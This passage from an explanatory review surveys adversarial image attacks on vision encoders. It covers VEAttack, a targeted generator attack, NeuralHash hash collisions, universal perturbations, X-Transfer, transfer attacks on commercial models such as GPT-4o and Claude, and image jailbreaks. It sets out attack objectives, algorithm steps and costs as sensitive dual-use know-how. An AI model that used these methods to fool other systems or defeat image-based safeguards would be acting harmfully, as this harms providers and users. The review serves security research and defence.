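| VEAttack, computed once | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

APGD did better on each kind of question when the attacker had prepared for that kind. Pulfer and colleagues found a similar pattern with DINOv2. An attack designed to disrupt segmentation, or outlining objects, left the classifier right on 41% of images. An attack on the patch embeddings reduced that to 0.1% and disrupted segmentation almost as much as the specialised attack did.

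Attacking only the encoder also takes less compute, because the attacker never runs the much larger language model. On one Nvidia A6000 card, Mei and colleagues needed 8.5 hours to attack the full set of COCO test images with 100 steps of their encoder-only attack, VEAttack. They estimate 25.5 hours for APGD and 41.9 for Ensemble, a stronger white-box attack, which makes VEAttack about five times as fast as Ensemble. Their headline figure, an eightfold speedup, comes from a run with half the steps and twice the budget. On their usual sample of 500 images, the attack took under 52 minutes, or about six seconds per image.

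Including the language model's internal features in the attack almost quadrupled the running time, while the results improved slightly on one set of captions and became slightly worse on the other. Full access still has some value, since Ensemble did more damage than VEAttack on all three datasets in the comparison, but an attacker with only the encoder gets most of the effect. The language models tested date from 2023, so the exact scores don't carry over to current systems, but the calculation doesn't depend on which language model comes after the encoder.

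### Steering towards a chosen answer

Making a system give one particular wrong answer is harder than just making it fail. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attempt this harder attack without knowing the downstream task. They choose a target picture, called the threat image, and try to give every other picture the same embedding as that image.

They don't run the step-by-step procedure separately for each picture. They train a second neural network, a generator G, that takes a picture x and outputs the change to add to it. While the victim's encoder stays fixed, training adjusts G to reduce

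2 · ‖f(x + G(x)) − f(x_t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small. Once trained, G can alter a new picture in a single pass.

Lei and colleagues tested this on small encoders that ten different training methods had produced, all from the CIFAR-10 image collection. They trained the generator on one collection of pictures and tested it on classifiers for another, each with ten categories. The table shows how often the classifier gave an altered picture the same label as the threat image, averaged over the ten encoders:

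| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 classifier | STL-10 classifier | Animals-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93% | 61% |
| STL-10 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Animals-10 | 99% | 95% | 98% |

Success rates varied widely around the 61%, from 21% for one encoder to 98% for another. Against a version of CLIP, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in eight of nine combinations of collections and 68% of the time in the ninth. The choice of threat image made little difference, with average success ranging from 84% to 100% for nine other threat images.

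These rates are hard to compare with those of attacks at 2/255 or 4/255, because Lei and colleagues clip the change to a limit ε but don't give its size. They report that the changes became noticeable when they raised the weight on the first term from 2 to 5. The attacker chooses the threat image but not the resulting label. If the threat image shows a spider and the victim's classifier has no category for spiders, the altered pictures get whatever label the classifier gives that spider.

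The best distance measure differs between the two kinds of attack. For pushing embeddings away, Mei and colleagues found cosine similarity worked much better than straight-line distance, possibly because straight-line distance concentrates the change in a few numbers that the next layer may ignore. For pulling embeddings towards a target, Lei and colleagues found straight-line distance reliable, while cosine similarity succeeded every time against some encoders and never against others. Two embeddings can point in the same direction but differ greatly in length, so a cosine similarity of 1 doesn't guarantee a match.

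### What a fixed encoder adds

An attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute an image's embedding before sending the image. If the victim is still using the same weights when the attacker sends it, the victim's encoder will produce the same embedding, apart from tiny rounding differences.

An attacker with a copy of the encoder can test images privately before sending any to the victim. Suppose a method works on one image in ten. The attacker can prepare 50 images, keep the five or so that work, and send only those. Without a copy, the attacker has to send untested images, about nine in ten of which will fail, and each failure may alert the victim. A low published success rate is therefore little comfort when the encoder is fixed and known, because the rate includes failures that the attacker would discard.

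A fixed encoder also makes it more worthwhile for an attacker to do a lot of work in advance. Training a generator like the one Lei and colleagues built makes more sense if it will produce thousands of altered pictures for the same encoder than if the encoder may change next week. *A Research Agenda* (2019) proposed dynamic models, which change over time, as a defence against attackers who repeat or build on earlier attacks.

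If the downstream system is private, an attacker rehearsing the attack can check the embedding but not the final answer. The image must also reach the encoder unaltered. Pulfer and colleagues concede that their attack does not withstand resizing or flipping, so a website that shrinks every uploaded photograph could spoil it by accident. An attacker who knows the website's resizing method can often include it in the gradient calculation, since common methods are differentiable.

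The extra time a frozen encoder gives an attacker matters less for a quick digital attack on public weights than for an attack that requires printing and placing a physical object or first obtaining the weights. If the victim switches to a new public encoder, an attacker who can compute an image in six seconds can start again the same day.

### Weights that are fixed but not published: NeuralHash

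In 2021, Apple announced NeuralHash, a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse before a user's device uploaded them to iCloud. Apple published a technical summary but not the encoder's weights. The software had to include the encoder to scan pictures on the device, so anyone with a suitable device had a copy of the weights.

NeuralHash shrinks a picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and an encoder with 1.8 million weights turns it into an embedding of 128 numbers. A fixed matrix converts the embedding into 96 numbers. The system keeps only the sign of each number, which gives a 96-bit code called a hash. Similar pictures should get similar hashes, so the system can compare a user's picture with a database of hashes of illegal pictures without storing the illegal pictures themselves.

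Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, 2021) extracted the encoder and the matrix from a Mac and rebuilt them in standard research software that could calculate gradients. To check the copy, they hashed 100,000 pictures with it and with a separately extracted version. The two disagreed on one bit out of 9.6 million, so an attacker could test an attack on the copy with confidence before using it.

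They first tried to change a picture's hash, as someone hiding illegal material would. They succeeded with all 10,000 test pictures, after about five steps on average. Changing one bit is a weak test, since a database search could also accept near matches, so they repeated the attack and required more bits to change. They could flip more than half the bits of every picture's hash while keeping the picture very similar to the original.

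Struppek and colleagues then tried to alter harmless pictures so that their hashes matched ones in a database, as someone trying to frame an innocent user might. They used 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in database and aimed each test picture at the closest hash in it. This worked for 90.8% of the pictures but took about 1,190 steps on average. The largest change to any pixel value averaged about 16% of the full range, roughly ten times a budget of 4/255. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour, though the researchers describe the changes in most as barely noticeable. As in the other experiments, reaching a particular target was much harder than moving away from the original output.

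Attackers needed the weights mainly to control the hash precisely. Without them, someone could still flip a picture horizontally in an ordinary editor, which changed 29% of its hash bits on average, and flip it back later. Matching all 96 bits of a chosen hash while keeping the picture recognisable is much harder, and the gradient, computed from the weights, made this feasible.

Struppek and colleagues suggest running a second hash on the server, out of attackers' reach. An image prepared to fool the first hash would then probably not fool the second, but the provider would need to read the images, which undermines the privacy argument for scanning on the device. They also suggest keeping users from calculating gradients. They expect an updated encoder to be vulnerable to the same attacks, since it would also have to be on the device.

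By October 2021, other people had published programs for making NeuralHash collisions. Apple postponed the scanning plan in September of that year and abandoned it in December 2022. Critics had objected to the plan's effects on privacy as well as its reliability, so the attacks were at most part of the reason for these decisions.

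## One perturbation for many inputs

Most of the attacks described so far compute a separate change for every image. A universal perturbation is a single change, computed once, that an attacker can add to almost any image. Adding it takes no gradients and almost no computing time. The longer the victim keeps the same weights, the more times the attacker can use the perturbation without recomputing it.

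### How to find one

A universal perturbation is a change δ that satisfies

P[h(f(x + δ)) ≠ h(f(x))] ≥ r, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

P is the share of all images of some kind, such as ordinary photographs, and r is the share the attacker wants to fool, say 0.8. Unlike in the earlier definition, δ must be the same for every x. The fooling rate is the share of images that δ actually fools.

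For the weighted-sum encoder in the previous section, the best change depended only on the signs of the weights, so it was already universal: it raised the output z by 2.36 for any image. But raising z doesn't help an attacker with every image. If a classifier answers "cat" when z is high and "dog" when it is low, raising z can change a "dog" answer to "cat" but won't change a "cat" answer. In a deep network, the gradient also differs from image to image, so it isn't obvious that one change could work for most of them.

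In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single perturbation δ can fool a classifier on many images. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current δ fails to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to δ, and scales or clips the total back to the budget. It makes several passes, until δ fools the classifier on enough of the sample. With 10,000 sample images and a budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbations fooled six classifiers on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images. With only 500 sample images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, the method still fooled one of the classifiers on more than 30% of new images.

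Attacks on encoders usually average over the sample instead:

minimise (1/N) · Σⱼ cos(f(xⱼ + δ), f(xⱼ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The procedure is the projected gradient descent described earlier, except that each step adds the same δ to every image in a batch and updates δ using the average gradient. Averaging tends to cancel out effects peculiar to one image and preserve those common to many.

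### Why such perturbations exist

A classifier's decision boundary is where two labels are equally likely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reasoned that if the boundaries near different images ran in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the classifier. Random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to do this, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Their perturbation fooled the classifier on 85% of images at a length of 2,000.

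They then calculated the shortest path from each of many images to the decision boundary and found that most paths lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random change of length 2,000 changed the classifier's label for 10% of images, while a random combination of the 100 main directions did so for 38%.

That left much of the 85% unexplained, and a year later the same researchers revised their account in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). They calculated that if boundaries are flat, the perturbation length needed grows with the square root of the number of shared directions. Deep networks have too many shared directions for flat boundaries to explain such small perturbations, so curved boundaries are a better explanation.

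Suppose an image is one unit from a boundary. If the boundary is straight, the image never crosses it by moving parallel to it. But if the boundary is a circle of radius 5 with the image inside, an image moving at right angles to the shortest way out crosses it after √(5² − 4²) = 3 units. If the boundary curves around many images like this along the same direction, moving them in that direction will carry them all across, even if it isn't the shortest way out for any of them.

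Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such directions in real networks. They identified the directions in a small classifier using 100 images, and random combinations of them fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. The directions from the flat-boundary account fooled it on far fewer.

Since almost any combination works, a network has many universal perturbations, and training it to resist a few leaves it vulnerable to the others. In the 2016 experiments, retraining a classifier on images altered with ten universal perturbations lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed one from 94% to 76%. A second round of retraining brought no further improvement.

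Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) generalized the geometry in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved lower bounds on the fooling rate of perturbations confined to a few directions, including the universal case of a single direction. The bounds depend on how near the images are to the decision boundary and how closely the chosen directions match the model's gradients.

Other researchers studied what the network detects. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, a classifier's output for an altered image correlates strongly with its output for the universal perturbation alone, and only weakly with its output for the original image. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) adds that this isn't true of perturbations made for a single image. The network seems to treat a universal perturbation as an image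 itself, and to respond to it more strongly than to the original. This is compatible with the geometric account. Both explanations are based mainly on studies of classifiers, so they may not fully apply to encoders.

### From classifiers to encoders

An encoder has no labels and therefore no decision boundary, so an attacker can move an image's embedding a long way and still leave it among images of the same category. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem with AdvEncoder, a generator network that turns a fixed input of random noise into one perturbation for many images. Its training pushes each altered image's embedding away from the original and also rewards changes to fine texture, on which image networks rely heavily. The aim is to move the embeddings far enough that a classifier later trained on the encoder will misclassify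 the altered images.

At a budget of 10/255, AdvEncoder's average success rate against small encoders from fourteen training methods was between 61% and 88%, depending on the training method and the encoder's training data. In a comparison on six encoders, AdvEncoder succeeded 53% to 62% of the time and the 2016 algorithm 42% to 49%, although the older algorithm also had access to a complete classifier. Some other methods came within a few points of AdvEncoder. AdvEncoder's adversarial patch, which covered 3% of the image, did much better, at 82% to 91%.

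*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to CLIP, which compares images with text. A photograph of a dog can move into the region of cat photographs and still be closest to the caption "dog", so AdvCLIP trains a patch both to separate images from their matching captions and to change which images are neighbours. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know what task it will be used for.

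In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues asked which part of the encoder to attack. In each layer of a CLIP-type encoder, every image patch gathers information from the others in the form of value vectors. Attacking the value vectors in every layer changed LLaVA-1.5's one-word answers on 22% of images, but attacking only those in the middle layers changed them on 94%. Kim and colleagues suggest that attacking everything at once weakens the effect because many parts of the encoder resist change.

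Their perturbation has a budget of 16/255 and took 3.2 hours to compute for LLaVA-1.5, against 20.4 hours for attacks that run the whole vision-language model. The table shows scores on general questions about images (VQAv2):

| Model | Unaltered images | Universal attack on the encoder's output | Universal attack on middle-layer value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 | 72.1 | 0.3 |
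| LLaVA | 56.6 | 50.7 | 2.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 69.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 |

The two LLaVA models share an encoder, and the same perturbation fooled both. Their scores fell far below chance because they often produced repetitive or meaningless text. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the four models, choosing the middle layers made little difference, so the near-total failure of the LLaVA models may not be typical.

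### X-Transfer

The attackers in these experiments had the victim's encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding a perturbation that also works on encoders the attacker has never seen. The method uses a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP encoders as surrogates, since a perturbation that fools a varied pool should also fool other encoders.

Running 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, so X-Transfer runs only some of them. Each step goes as follows:

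1. Give every surrogate a score, Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ).
2. Select the k surrogates with the highest scores.
3. Add the current δ to a batch of images and calculate how similar the altered embeddings are to the originals in each selected surrogate.
4. Change δ slightly to lower the average similarity, and clip it to the budget.
5. Update Rᵢ for the selected surrogates.

Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity for surrogate i, so it is high when δ has not yet fooled that surrogate. The second term is larger for surrogates the method has rarely selected, where nᵢ is the number of times it has selected surrogate i and n is the total number of selections. Suppose that after 100 selections, the method has selected surrogate A 50 times, with an average similarity of 0.9, and surrogate B 5 times, with an average of 0.3. A scores 0.9 + 0.43 = 1.33 and B scores 0.3 + 1.36 = 1.66. The method selects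 B because it has rarely checked B, even though δ already seems to fool it.

Huang and colleagues tested the results on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, with a budget of 12/255 for X-Transfer. They define success as the percentage by which a score falls, so halving a classifier's accuracy counts as 50%. The first eight rows of the table are classification tasks, in which CLIP compares an image with written category names:

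| Task | Best earlier attack | Same objective, one surrogate | X-Transfer, 16 surrogates | X-Transfer, 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Food | 51.3% | 49.9% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 40.4% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 63.4% |
| Cars | 39.2% | 26.3% | 52.1% | 64.6% |
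| STL-10 | 28.2% | 19.2% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 37.9% | 27.6% | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 43.8% | 42.3% | 63.7% | 71.8% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 35.7% | 34.5% | 58.8% | 65.8% |

The best earlier attack varies from row to row. The one with the highest average reached 51.6% over the eight classification tasks, compared with 75.6% for X-Transfer with 64 surrogates. AdvCLIP, designed mainly as a patch for a known encoder, averaged about 3%, which reflects how poorly it transfers to other encoders.

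The size of the pool seems to matter more than the scoring rule. A single surrogate averaged 48.4%. With a pool of 16, random selection gave 66.9% and the scoring rule gave 69.2%. The rule mainly saves computing time, since running one well-chosen surrogate per step did about as well as running all 16.

The same perturbations also affected complete vision-language models, though usually less. Each cell gives the best earlier attack first and X-Transfer with 64 surrogates second:

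| Model | Captions (COCO) | Knowledge questions (OK-VQA) | Questions from blind users (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 22.9% / 53.3% | 13.4% / 28.3% | 31.4% / 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.2% / 29.6% | 11.7% / 31.5% | 28.8% / 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% / 28.6% | 6.3% / 17.6% | 8.7% / 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | 13.0% / 64.1% | 17.2% / 53.7% | 42.8% / 67.3% |

X-Transfer was better in every case except MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz. Most of these models still kept more than half their score, which would disappoint an attacker who needs a particular image to fail.

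*LAMP* (2026) targets models that take several images at once. It reports success rates of 72.6% on captions and 73.4% on knowledge questions against one such model, Mantis-CLIP, compared with 23.2% and 29.5% for X-Transfer. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) computes a universal patch for infrared images. Patches computed on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded at least 94% of the time against that encoder, but their success rate averaged only 31% to 51% across the encoders tested.

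### What the attacker gives up

A universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single image. In the 2016 experiments, the noise length of 20,000 was about √n times the length of the shortest path to the boundary, where n is the number of pixel values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388, so the shortest path was about 50 long. The universal perturbation had a length of 2,000, about 40 times that of the shortest path.

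The difference is also large for encoders. The per-image attack by Mei and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score by 94% at a budget of 2/255. X-Transfer cut the score of the related LLaVA-7B by 30% at 12/255, although part of that gap arises because the attack was made without access to the victim's encoder. Kim and colleagues had that access, but they used eight times Mei and colleagues' budget. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which alters both images and text, acknowledges that its attack still transfers poorly in some cases, particularly at low budgets.

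Ordinary image handling can also weaken the pattern. When Kim and colleagues saved their altered images as high-quality JPEGs, the attack's success rate in changing one-word answers fell from 96% to 49% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 96% to 89% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Using the same perturbation on many inputs gives a defender a repeated pattern to look for. Suppose one user uploads 400 unrelated photographs with the same perturbation, and a given pixel normally varies by about 60 colour levels between photographs. Averaging the photographs reduces that variation to about 60/√400 = 3 levels, while a perturbation of 12 levels stays at 12. A defender who subtracts the average of ordinary photographs from this average would see most of the pattern.

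Inputs altered by a shared perturbation can also be recognisable. In the 2016 experiments, most altered images received one of a few labels. AdvEncoder's altered images cluster together in embedding space, away from normal ones. Kim and colleagues found that different images produced nearly the same value vectors once they carried the perturbation. X-Transfer's patterns often look like buildings mixed with nonsense text, and Huang and colleagues found that the more effective patterns were also clearer to the human eye. An attacker can switch between several perturbations to avoid recognition, but has to make each one.

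### What a longer-lived encoder saves the attacker

If an attack costs C dollars to prepare and the attacker uses it u times a month for T months, each use costs C / (u · T). The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any known attacker. They assume 500 uses a month and an attack that works until the victim replaces the encoder:

| Lifetime of the encoder | Uses | Cost per use if preparation costs $2,000 | Cost per use if preparation costs $10 |
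|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | $4.00 | 2 cents |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 67 cents | 0.3 cents |
| 12 months | 6,000 | 33 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 24 months | 12,000 | 17 cents | 0.1 cents |

Keeping the encoder for two years instead of one month cuts the attacker's cost per use by a factor of 24. If the encoder were replaced every month, the attacker would have to spend $48,000 over two years for the same 12,000 uses. Both figures assume that each new encoder stops the old attack, an assumption that a later section examines.

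The $10 column is closer to the cost of a digital attack on a public encoder. Kim and colleagues needed 3.2 hours on a graphics card, which would cost about $10 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. At that price, replacing the encoder every month would raise the attacker's cost to only 2 cents a use, which is unlikely to deter anyone. Huang and colleagues have also published ready-made perturbations, which attackers can use without paying for any computation. The $2,000 column is more realistic when the attacker has to extract secret weights or build and test a physical object.

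How soon the defender detects a perturbation can matter more than how long the encoder stays in service. If the defender blocks the $2,000 perturbation after 100 uses, each use has cost the attacker $20, whether the encoder is in service for one month or 24.

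## Transfer to systems that share or resemble the encoder

The same altered image may work on more than one system for either of two reasons. In shared-encoder transfer, two products contain the same encoder with the same weights, so the image produces the same wrong embedding in both, and only the downstream systems differ. In surrogate transfer, the target's encoder is different or secret, so the attacker has to prepare the image on substitute encoders, called surrogates. Surrogate transfer is less reliable, but it can reach systems whose makers have published nothing.

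### A few encoders in many systems

Open vision-language models draw on a small group of public encoders. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) names CLIP and DINO as the two predominant kinds. DINO learns from images without captions. *Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025) describes CLIP as one of the most popular encoders in vision-language models. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study that systematically paired language models with CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP is a variant of CLIP with a different training loss, and SigLIP2 is its successor. None of these papers measures what share of systems uses each encoder.

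CLIP may be losing its place as the most popular encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of an encoder and a language model by their average score on eleven tests. Combinations that use SigLIP2 take the top six places, with averages of 54.1 to 55.0. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks 25th with one language model (49.8) and 36th with another (47.8). Developers who choose an encoder from such a ranking will tend to choose the same one, so a move away from CLIP wouldn't necessarily make systems more diverse.

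However, two products that use SigLIP2 may have different weights. The top six places include four versions of it, which differ in size or in the image resolution they accept. An image computed for one version can work against another only by surrogate transfer, although their similar training probably helps.

### Why an attack carries over to a different encoder

Surrogate transfer needs an explanation because separately trained networks can have very different weights. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reports that one group of researchers compared models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that their weights were not similar. The survey lists several rival explanations for transfer, two of which have been especially influential.

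*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributed adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the training images that help a network predict the right answer but are brittle and make no sense to people. Suppose the cat photographs in a training set have slightly more of a fine horizontal texture than the dog photographs. A network trained for accuracy will use that texture, and so will another network trained on similar photographs. An attacker who adds the texture to a picture of a dog can then fool both.

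The other explanation is geometric. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the adversarial examples that fooled two small handwritten-digit networks spanned 25 independent directions. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the results as showing that two models' decision boundaries were, on average, closer to each other than to the images. If the boundary in some direction is 10 units from an image in one network and 11 in the other, a step of 12 units crosses both.

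The weighted-sum encoder from earlier gives a sense of how much overlap an attacker needs. With the encoder's own weights and a budget of 4/255, the attacker could raise its output z by 2.36. Suppose the weights are secret and the attacker uses the signs of a surrogate's weights instead:

| Signs on which the surrogate and the target agree | Rise in z at 4/255 | Rise in z at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
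| 50% (unrelated) | about 0 | about 0 |
| 55% | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 62.5% | 0.59 | 2.36 |
| 100% (same weights) | 2.36 | 9.45 |

Even at 55% agreement, a budget of 4/255 moves z by slightly more than 0.22, its typical size for an unaltered image. At 62.5% agreement, an attacker without the weights can compensate by using four times the budget. Attacks that rely on surrogates also tend to use large budgets against real encoders, although real encoders are not weighted sums.

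The two explanations are compatible, since networks that rely on the same fragile patterns should be vulnerable in overlapping directions. Neither makes transfer inevitable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* gave a counterexample to the hypothesis that an attack will transfer whenever both models are accurate and vulnerable. On a modified set of digits, attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

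Later work supports parts of both accounts. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations added to the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to compute them, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the classifiers' internal layers rarely transferred. One would expect this if the networks respond to the same patterns in the images but represent them differently inside.

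The idea that the shared patterns make no sense to people has less support. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. The X-Transfer patterns and attacks on commercial models are also evidence against the idea. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations resembling evenly distributed noise usually failed to transfer, while those containing recognisable details of the target image transferred much better.

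Li and colleagues also found that matching whole images brought the embeddings closest to the target's on the surrogates, but the attack transferred worst. Matching random crops gave a looser fit and transferred far better. The closer fit probably exploited peculiarities of the surrogates that the victims didn't share.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a system with some surrogates that are similar to it and some that are different. The paper considers it likely infeasible to map in advance how each surrogate's vulnerabilities overlap with the system's.

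### Attacks on commercial models

Li and colleagues used three public CLIP encoders to prepare images, which they then sent to commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Each attack altered an ordinary picture to try to make the model describe a different, chosen picture. They had the model describe both the altered picture and the chosen one, then had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, counting any score above 0.3 as a success. They also labelled pictures with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the attacked model's description.

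| Victim | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | All keywords matched at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% | 3% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's title holds for the OpenAI models at the largest budget and the lowest threshold. Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions have the same general theme but aren't highly similar. In a larger test with 1,000 images, the success rate against GPT-4o was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.8. So the attack usually moved GPT-4o's description towards the chosen picture, but made it a close match much less often.

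Models that reason at length before answering were about as vulnerable as those that don't. OpenAI's o1 described the chosen picture 94% of the time. The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 did so 35% of the time, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the same vision components have processed the image.

Two papers from 2026 report stronger attacks on newer models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, used 1,000 pairs of pictures and a threshold of 0.5. Their surrogates were three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and a small open vision-language model called InternVL3-1B. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used 100 pairs, four CLIP encoders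 and the success measure from the 2025 paper, several of whose authors also worked on this one. Both groups kept the budget of 16/255 and reran the 2025 attack for comparison:

| Victim | Tested by | 2025 attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 68% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Wang and colleagues | 23% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Wang and colleagues | 44% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Wang and colleagues | 28% | 70% |
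| Claude 4.6 | Wang and colleagues | 44% | 69% |
| Claude 4.7 | Wang and colleagues | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 85% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues set a stricter threshold, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable. But their 68% for the 2025 attack on GPT-4o is close to the 61% that Li and colleagues reported at the same threshold, which is some reassurance that the original result holds up. An older attack scored 0% against all six commercial systems that Wang and colleagues tested, so the judge doesn't seem to count unrelated descriptions as successes.

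The figures from Zhao and colleagues are less precise. With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, and a separate comparison in the same paper gives 68% for Astra. When they added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to their surrogates, the rates rose to 73% for Astra and 75% for Sol. Rates on the stricter keyword measure are again much lower. With the four CLIP encoders, Astra's descriptions matched every keyword for 20% of the pictures, Sol's for 16% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's for 48%. They also say that all the attacks they tested remain weak against Astra and Sol at 4/255.

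Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. The 2025 attack was less effective against newer OpenAI models but more effective against newer Anthropic models. Its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two tests used different judges, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues also found Claude 4.7 slightly easier to fool than Claude 4.6.

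Wang and colleagues needed a modest amount of computing time, about 109 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 card, compared with about six seconds for the easier task of disrupting a known encoder.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective against commercial models than against open ones, and attributes this to a larger gap between surrogate and victim. The companies don't disclose their encoders, so outsiders can't measure that gap. Some commercial encoders might descend from a public one, which would make some of the successful attacks closer to shared-encoder transfer. The same may be true of Wang and colleagues' tests on open models, because two of the six victims belong to the same InternVL family as one of the surrogates.

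### Images meant to control what a model says

The attacks on commercial models change what a model perceives, but other attacks try to control its output. For example, attackers can compute an image that works as a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images transfer among more than 40 open models. Most of these models combined CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2 with various language models. The researchers adjusted each image until the attacked model gave harmful and useful answers to a set of requests, then tried the image on the other models.

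An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, about as quickly as it would have jailbroken one, but it didn't jailbreak any model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-identical models. In one test, four models started from the same encoder, language model and connecting network, and differed only in how much additional training data their makers had used. An image computed on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. When the image was computed on a group of eight models that closely resembled the target, transfer was nearly complete in most cases.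 It failed against a target whose makers had first trained the connecting network on its own, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this network plays a critical role.

These results count against the idea that every attack transfers between systems that share an encoder. They are also a practical counterexample to the 2017 hypothesis, since every model was vulnerable but the attacks didn't transfer.

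Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why image jailbreaks failed to transfer. Schaeffer is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent review, though their paper cites a separate team that also failed to transfer image jailbreaks. The explanation starts with two networks that give the same output for every input but represent it differently inside. Suppose one represents an image as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while the other represents it as (1, 3) and outputs the second. Both output 3, and any change to the image affects both outputs equally. But adding (1, 0) to each network's internal representation raises the first network's output to 4 and leaves the second's at 3.

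In larger networks, the chance of a match is very small. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, with H numbers in each, the share of an internal attack's effect that carries over has an average size of about

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

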